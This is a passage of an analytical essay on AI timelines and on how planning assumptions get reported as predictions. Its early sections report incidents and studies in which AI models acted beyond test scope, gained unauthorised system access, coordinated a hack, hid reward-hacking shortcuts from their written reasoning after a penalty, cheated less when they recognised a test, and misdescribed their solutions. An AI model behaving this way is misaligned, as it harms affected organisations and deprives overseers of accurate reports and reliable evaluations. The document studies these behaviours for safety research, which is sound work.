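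Outside checks on this reasoning were limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR expected different terms for future work.

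### Incidents in security tests

Anthropic raised its assessment to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. In the most serious set, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to generally released models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

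That is about 21% of the runs, but the sample is small, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The runs involved a hard hacking task with safeguards off, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the model would do this in ordinary use. The runs do show that training had not reliably taught the model to stay within the limits of a task. *making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that Anthropic published its August risk report before it had reviewed these transcripts.

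Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. If Claude believed them, it had some reason to think it was harming nobody, so these cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than the British ones.

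The incidents are more informative about monitoring. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about how often such incidents happen, but a seven-month delay in finding one would matter a great deal if the model could cause a catastrophe.

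OpenAI, like Anthropic, had an incident that year. Its agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. Cotra was one of three investigators for METR's report on the case, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

These models misbehaved where people could eventually see it, which gave companies a warning and a chance to respond. That doesn't closely match the end of Cotra's story, in which a model behaves perfectly until it can win. *making sense of the misalignment risk model* interprets Anthropic as saying that the known problems come from models trying to do well at their assigned tasks. That motive is less alarming than a wish for power, but for Cotra it mattered less than the capability, because a system determined enough to succeed at its tasks could also come to see human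 control as an obstacle.

### When a penalty hides the problem

Google published a result in October 2026 that bears directly on Cotra's claim about penalties. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies read it for signs of trouble. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The penalty had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

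Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from the accompanying safety report. Over the course of training:

- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in its actual solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the 26% increase reflects an equal increase in the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while a supervisor who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

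Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the mentions to stop in the other run, which is why Google does not penalise its models' reasoning.

The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones. It also doesn't show that the model was deliberately hiding anything. Training may have made certain words rarer without making shortcuts less rewarding. Either way, a supervisor can rely less on the reasoning to tell what the model does.

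The result is mixed evidence on whether current methods are sufficient. An obvious safety measure can make matters worse while appearing to work, as Cotra expected. However, researchers discovered this in a small experiment and found a simple way to avoid it. This kind of trial and error can improve current methods a lot, but each round takes time, and it works only on problems that leave some trace.

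Researchers still can't say in general which features of training make bad behaviour more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure these effects. According to its summary, qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion. If transformative AI arrived within a year or two, companies might have to train it before this work had produced dependable rules.

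### Models that can tell when they are being tested

A company can only know whether its safety methods suffice if its tests are informative. Some recent results are encouraging. Dragan and Popa reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its scores. But good results are weaker evidence of safety if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

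*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time in a situation designed to tempt it to. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence had barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Anyone who relied on the 7% figure would underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats without that sentence by a factor of almost five.

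This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice called it very tentative. The newer model also cheated less than the older one with or without the sentence, which could be a real improvement. On a wider set of tests it appeared to cheat about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But peralice at first mistook some cases of cheating for errors by the automatic grader, because the model had described its solutions inaccurately.

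Anthropic's own audits provide similar evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that investigators used tools that show part of what happens inside a model. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, they found that treating the situation as a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. The awareness might have made the model more careful, or it might have affected only minor choices.

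Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence of good behaviour if a badly behaved model can recognise tests. Suppose an evaluator is 80% sure that a model is well behaved, and that a well-behaved model passes 95% of the time. If a badly behaved model can't recognise tests and passes 20% of the time, a pass raises the evaluator's confidence to 95%. If it can recognise tests and so passes 90% of the time, a pass raises that confidence to only 81%.

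The tools that detected this awareness are an advance. Karnofsky's 2022 scenario assumed that researchers could say little about a model's internal workings, and Cotra left methods that use a model's internal computation out of her baseline. Companies now have more than the basic precautions in her argument, so her conclusion doesn't apply directly to them. It is uncertain whether these tools will improve as quickly as models learn to recognise tests, and early arrival leaves less time to improve them.

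### How much research fits into a year

Calendar time is only a rough measure of the time available for safety research, because AI increasingly speeds up AI development. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI has accelerated research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's research process as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of it.

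If a company's closest rival is 12 months behind at the old pace of research, and both now work 1.9 times as fast, the rival needs only about 6 months to reach the leader's present position. By the same calculation, Magma's safe delay of 6 to 24 months would shrink to about 3 to 13 months. If only the leader had sped up, its lead would grow instead, and it could safely wait longer.

Faster research need not make safety methods less adequate if AI accelerates safety work as much as everything else. Some safety work is easy to speed up, such as searching software for security holes. Karnofsky noted in 2022 that other measures, such as developing a secure operating system, could take much longer. Public institutions are slower still. If AI progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, a legislature that needed 18 months to pass a law would finish after AI had advanced by almost three years' worth of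 progress at the old pace.

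## How planning assumptions have been reported and used as predictions

The newspapers that exaggerated the delay to AI 2027 were writing about a forecast. In other cases, an author claimed only that an early date was possible, or assumed one for planning. Readers can compare the author's original words with how journalists and planners used them.

### The 2022 nearcasts

The nearcasts that Karnofsky and Cotra published in 2022 would be the most direct test, but there is little record of how others described them. No journalist or researcher seems to have reported the Magma scenario as a prediction that transformative AI was a year away. One early reader understood the method but objected to the name "nearcasting" because it made the method sound too much like forecasting. The reader said that nowcasting has a track record and quick feedback, which speculation about AI lacks, and proposed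 a name beginning with "scenario planning" instead.

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research also used Karnofsky's nearcast correctly. He cited it as one idea of what people should do if AI came soon, and thought it was not enough given the stakes.

This doesn't show that nobody misread the nearcasts. They appeared mainly on specialist sites, where readers probably knew the usual caveats, and their titles had no year for a headline writer to repeat. Someone who took them for predictions would have had little reason to say so in print.

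### Google DeepMind and 2030

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) described how Google DeepMind planned to prevent AGI from seriously harming humanity. They considered AGI that would match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They were "highly uncertain" about when companies would develop powerful AI, but found it "plausible" that this would happen by 2030.

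Because time might be short, they planned an "anytime" approach, using safety measures that a company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them. So they concentrated on measures that fit the way companies already train AI. They left out research that might take many years but could eventually offer more safety, such as checking AI systems with formal mathematical methods, though they thought this research was also worth funding.

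Like a nearcast, the plan focuses on early arrival and current methods. It would make sense even if arrival by 2030 were fairly unlikely, since measures prepared early would still be available if AI came late. Shah and colleagues also gave reasons not to trust any single date. Cotra's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI had moved from 2052 to 2040 in two years. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 had given a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and in a survey a year later that date was 2047. In an analysis of 95 older predictions, those made by experts contradicted one another and were much like those of non-experts.

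Five accounts of the paper kept different amounts of this uncertainty: Google's announcement (2025); Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025); Clark's newsletter item in *Import AI 407* (2025); Nolan's Fortune article, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (2025); and NDTV's *AI Could Achieve Human-Like Intelligence By 2030 And 'Destroy Mankind', Google Predicts*.

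| Account | Wording about the date | What happened to the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Google | "could be here within the coming years" | The announcement presents AGI as a possibility, without mentioning how uncertain the date is |
| Axios | "could plausibly arrive by 2030" | Kept, with a remark that the date is difficult to predict |
| Clark | "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030" in the headline | Restored just below, where 2030 is "a possibility" |
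| Nolan | "predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030" in the headline | Restored in the article, which quotes both "plausible" and "highly uncertain" |
| NDTV | "Google Predicts" in the headline, "as early as 2030" in the article | Left out, apart from the word "could" |

The Fortune article explained what the paper said about 2030, but anyone who saw only the headline would have taken a possibility for a forecast. Nolan also described Google's position as a slightly longer timeline than that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected AI to surpass people at almost everything within two to three years. But Amodei gave a time by which he expected such AI, while Shah and colleagues gave a time by which they thought it might exist, and a person who expected AGI in 2045 could agree that 2030 was plausible.

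Fortune and NDTV distorted the paper more by connecting the date to human extinction. Both reported that AGI could arrive by 2030 and "permanently destroy humanity". Shah and colleagues had used that phrase to explain existential risks, which they gave as a clear example of "severe harm". In a separate paragraph, they wrote that AGI might pose a risk of severe harm, a category whose lower limit they deliberately left open and which could include disasters far short of extinction. They did not predict extinction in either passage, by 2030 or any other date.

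Reporters had actual forecasts they could cite. According to Nolan, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the paper's authors, had for decades given 2028 as his median date for AGI. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said that it would probably come in five to ten years. Reporters could fairly have written that Legg thought AGI more likely than not by 2030, but that was his own forecast, and the safety plan didn't depend on it.

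Nobody seems to have measured the harm from these errors. One visible effect is that critics appeared to dispute a claim the paper hadn't made. Fortune's summary mentioned experts who found the timeline too uncertain to evaluate properly, which is close to what Shah and colleagues had argued.

A number might have prevented some of the confusion, because "plausible" could mean 5% or 50%. Cotra's later forecast, which Shah and colleagues cited, gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030. If they agreed with it, they could have written, "We don't know when AGI will arrive, but there is perhaps a 15% chance by 2030, so we want safety measures ready by then." Google could also have repeated the uncertainty in its announcement, which was likely to reach people who would never open a 145-page paper. But better wording can't prevent every misreading. Axios reported the original accurately,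 while Fortune's headline contradicted a sentence quoted in the article below it.

### Hobbhahn's plan for 2027

In a January 2025 post, Hobbhahn called it plausible that by 2027 AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company without any loss of ability. He also imagined a company with a stronger belief, one that fully believed it would build AGI by 2027. That company would follow his plan but would not accept a delay of more than three months.

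He also assumed that safety researchers would have only improved versions of their existing tools, that there would be no major international treaties, and that nobody would stop racing. These premises are harsher than those of the Magma scenario, in which Magma can delay for at least six months. He thought a plan for this situation had to at least prevent theft of the company's most capable model and make sure that the first AI to substantially speed up safety research wasn't secretly working against the company. To make the second task easier, he wanted companies to keep models' written reasoning readable, even if that doubled the cost of ordinary uses.

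Hobbhahn then listed what he expected AI to be able to do in each year from 2024 to 2030, and called these dates "my median timelines". So for him, 2027 was both a planning assumption and a forecast at about even odds. He asked people with longer timelines only to give his scenario more than a 10% chance, and argued that this was enough to require a plan.

If no AI can replace a top researcher by the end of 2027, that will count somewhat against Hobbhahn's forecast. It won't refute the case for having a plan, because an event with a 10% or even a 50% chance often doesn't happen. But a defender couldn't truthfully say that Hobbhahn was only exploring a scenario.

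The readers who replied to *What's the short timeline plan?* mostly distinguished the premise from the forecast. One summarised the post as warning that AGI "might be developed by 2027". Another thought the arguments for short and long timelines were equally speculative, and concluded that people urgently needed a plan in case timelines were short. There is no clear sign that anyone mistook the premise for a confident prediction.

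Readers argued more about the other assumptions. One pointed out that Hobbhahn had left most of the work to companies and researchers. A plan built around the US government would look quite different, and might include explaining the risks to senior officials and deciding what the other companies should do if one gained an insurmountable lead. Hobbhahn said he would love to see someone write it.

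Two other readers disagreed about how freely planners can choose their assumptions. They discussed worlds where better algorithms matter more than scarce computing power, so almost anyone can build superintelligence and regulation is nearly useless. One reader thought planners should mostly ignore these worlds when deciding what to do, though not when predicting what will happen. The other was about 80% confident that we live in such a world, and didn't want to give up in 80% of cases. By the break-even rule, someone with that belief should ignore these worlds only if effort does more than four times as much good in the remaining 20% of cases as in these worlds. Planners still need to make that calculation when they label an assumption as a planning device.

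Hobbhahn did correct a different overstatement, in which he had worded a standard for acceptable risk as a prediction of disaster. He had written that any plan without his most important measures would very likely end in catastrophe. A reader who liked the plan objected that a company could omit one of those measures and still have a good chance. Hobbhahn agreed, and said it would be more accurate to say that the risk would clearly exceed what humanity should accept.

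A similar post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, has a less clear premise. It assumes "median AGI timelines of 2027" without arguing for them, then considers what three-year timelines would imply. But assuming a median is different from assuming a date, because someone whose median is 2027 still thinks there is about a 50% chance that AGI will take longer, and would want to prepare for that too. If the post was only meant to explore early arrival, "assume that AGI arrives in 2027" would have been clearer.

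### Treating a possible date as a deadline

Planners can also make this mistake themselves. In an essay for the blog Multiplier, Levin describes how people dismiss a slow plan by saying that transformative AI will probably arrive before the plan pays off. Even if they're right that this is likely, the plan might still pay off in time, and a large enough benefit could make it worth trying.

Toby Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) that most people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of trying to decide whether short or long timelines are correct. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years, so anyone confident of a narrow range has to assume that many equally capable people are wrong. Individual experts' timelines are also wide. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI early, but the distribution Ord examined gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving between 2027 and some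 time after 2050.

Ord also divided Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, which gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but a government that planned only for that term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

Ord warned policymakers against using this uncertainty to pick whichever credible date they prefer. He compared this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find that outcome credible. He also warned against waiting until the date becomes clear, because by then there would probably be time only for crude emergency measures.

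Ord thinks that naming a single year also causes trouble later. In his view, most people take it as the time when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, even if academics hope they will understand it as a median. If the year passes without the event, they may dismiss everyone associated with the date. Ord expects some of this in 2027, so the extent of the damage is not yet known.

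When a reader asked how to explain a distribution to people who don't think in statistics, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Another reader proposed giving three dates, with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arrival, but the first reader doubted that most people would follow them. Ord's sentence is probably better for a headline because it mentions two years, so neither looks like a deadline.

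The deadline error may already have kept Ord from doing some work. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. After it proved influential, he again thought there wasn't enough time for another book. He now believes he gave this argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI only about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If a book would be worthless in those cases and keep its full value in all others, it would retain about 80% of its expected value.

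That reduction matters only if another project is nearly as good. If Ord's next-best project would do half as much good as the book but took effect immediately, the book would still be the better choice unless the chance of arrival within five years was above 50%. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

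### A two-year course under one date and under many

Levin's example of a two-year master's degree that makes each later year of work 40% more valuable also shows how fragile a plan becomes when it depends on a single date. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, someone who starts work in January 2027 has seven years of useful work. Taking the degree first leaves five years worth 1.4 each, which also comes to seven, so the better choice depends on whether AI arrives before or after that date.

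Moving the arrival date by one year in either direction breaks the tie. If AI arrives at the end of 2032, the figures are 6 for going straight to work and 5.6 for the degree. If it arrives at the end of 2034, they are 8 for work and 8.4 for the degree. The person would have to know the arrival date to within a year to make the right choice, and hardly anyone claims to know it that precisely.

Now suppose the person accepts the chances that Ord took from Kokotajlo. For simplicity, assume that AI arrives halfway through a given term, that only work done before it arrives counts, and that the person has 20 years of work ahead if AI arrives after January 2037. Assume too that the benefit of the course lasts throughout. The last two columns give the equivalent in years of ordinary work.

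| When AI arrives | Chance | Straight to work | Course first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 1 | 0 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 4 | 2.8 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 8 | 8.4 |
| Later | 24% | 20 | 25.2 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 7.5 | 8.1 |

A person who planned only for the most likely term would skip the course, because 4 is more than 2.8. The course does worse in 63% of cases, but it gains enough when the term is long to be about 8% better over the whole distribution.

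A wide distribution doesn't always favour the slower option. If the degree stops making a difference after 2036, as Levin assumed, a person who takes the course and sees AI arrive late gets eight years worth 1.4 each and ten ordinary years, for a total of 21.2 instead of 25.2. The average for the course falls to 7.2, slightly below the 7.5 for going straight to work. The course has the higher average only if its benefit lasts about 12 years or more.

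### When concentrating on early dates is still right

Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival, because that is when the world would be least ready, so his argument doesn't imply that everyone should spread their effort evenly. He worries about people who already work on AI risk, because he suspects they may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and begun to bet on it. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

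One reader had almost the opposite complaint, that many people who study problems other than alignment assume there will be plenty of time, and that almost none of them ask how to solve those problems if AI comes soon. Each complaint could be true of a different part of the field.

Leverage can also reverse the decision about the course. Levin's rough multipliers, 3 for the period before 2029 and 1/3 for the period after 2036, change the averages in the table to 4.9 for going straight to work and 4.1 for taking the course. The person should then skip the course, even though they think there is a 72% chance that AI will arrive after January 2029.

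Levin adds that a master's degree is a fairly flexible investment, since it is useful in many of the worlds where AI doesn't come early. Research aimed specifically at late arrival is riskier, because the researcher has to guess what AI and the world will look like by then. Ord accepts that the world could be very different in 2035, with different leading companies, different governments and perhaps double-digit unemployment caused by AI. He sees this as a reason to do less work that depends on the details of today's world, and to consider policies that would be impossible now.

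Someone who skips the course because early work has more leverage still thinks they will probably be working after 2029, so they have reason to keep some savings and to avoid promising anyone that AI will have arrived by then. Someone who treated 2029 as a deadline would see little point in either precaution.
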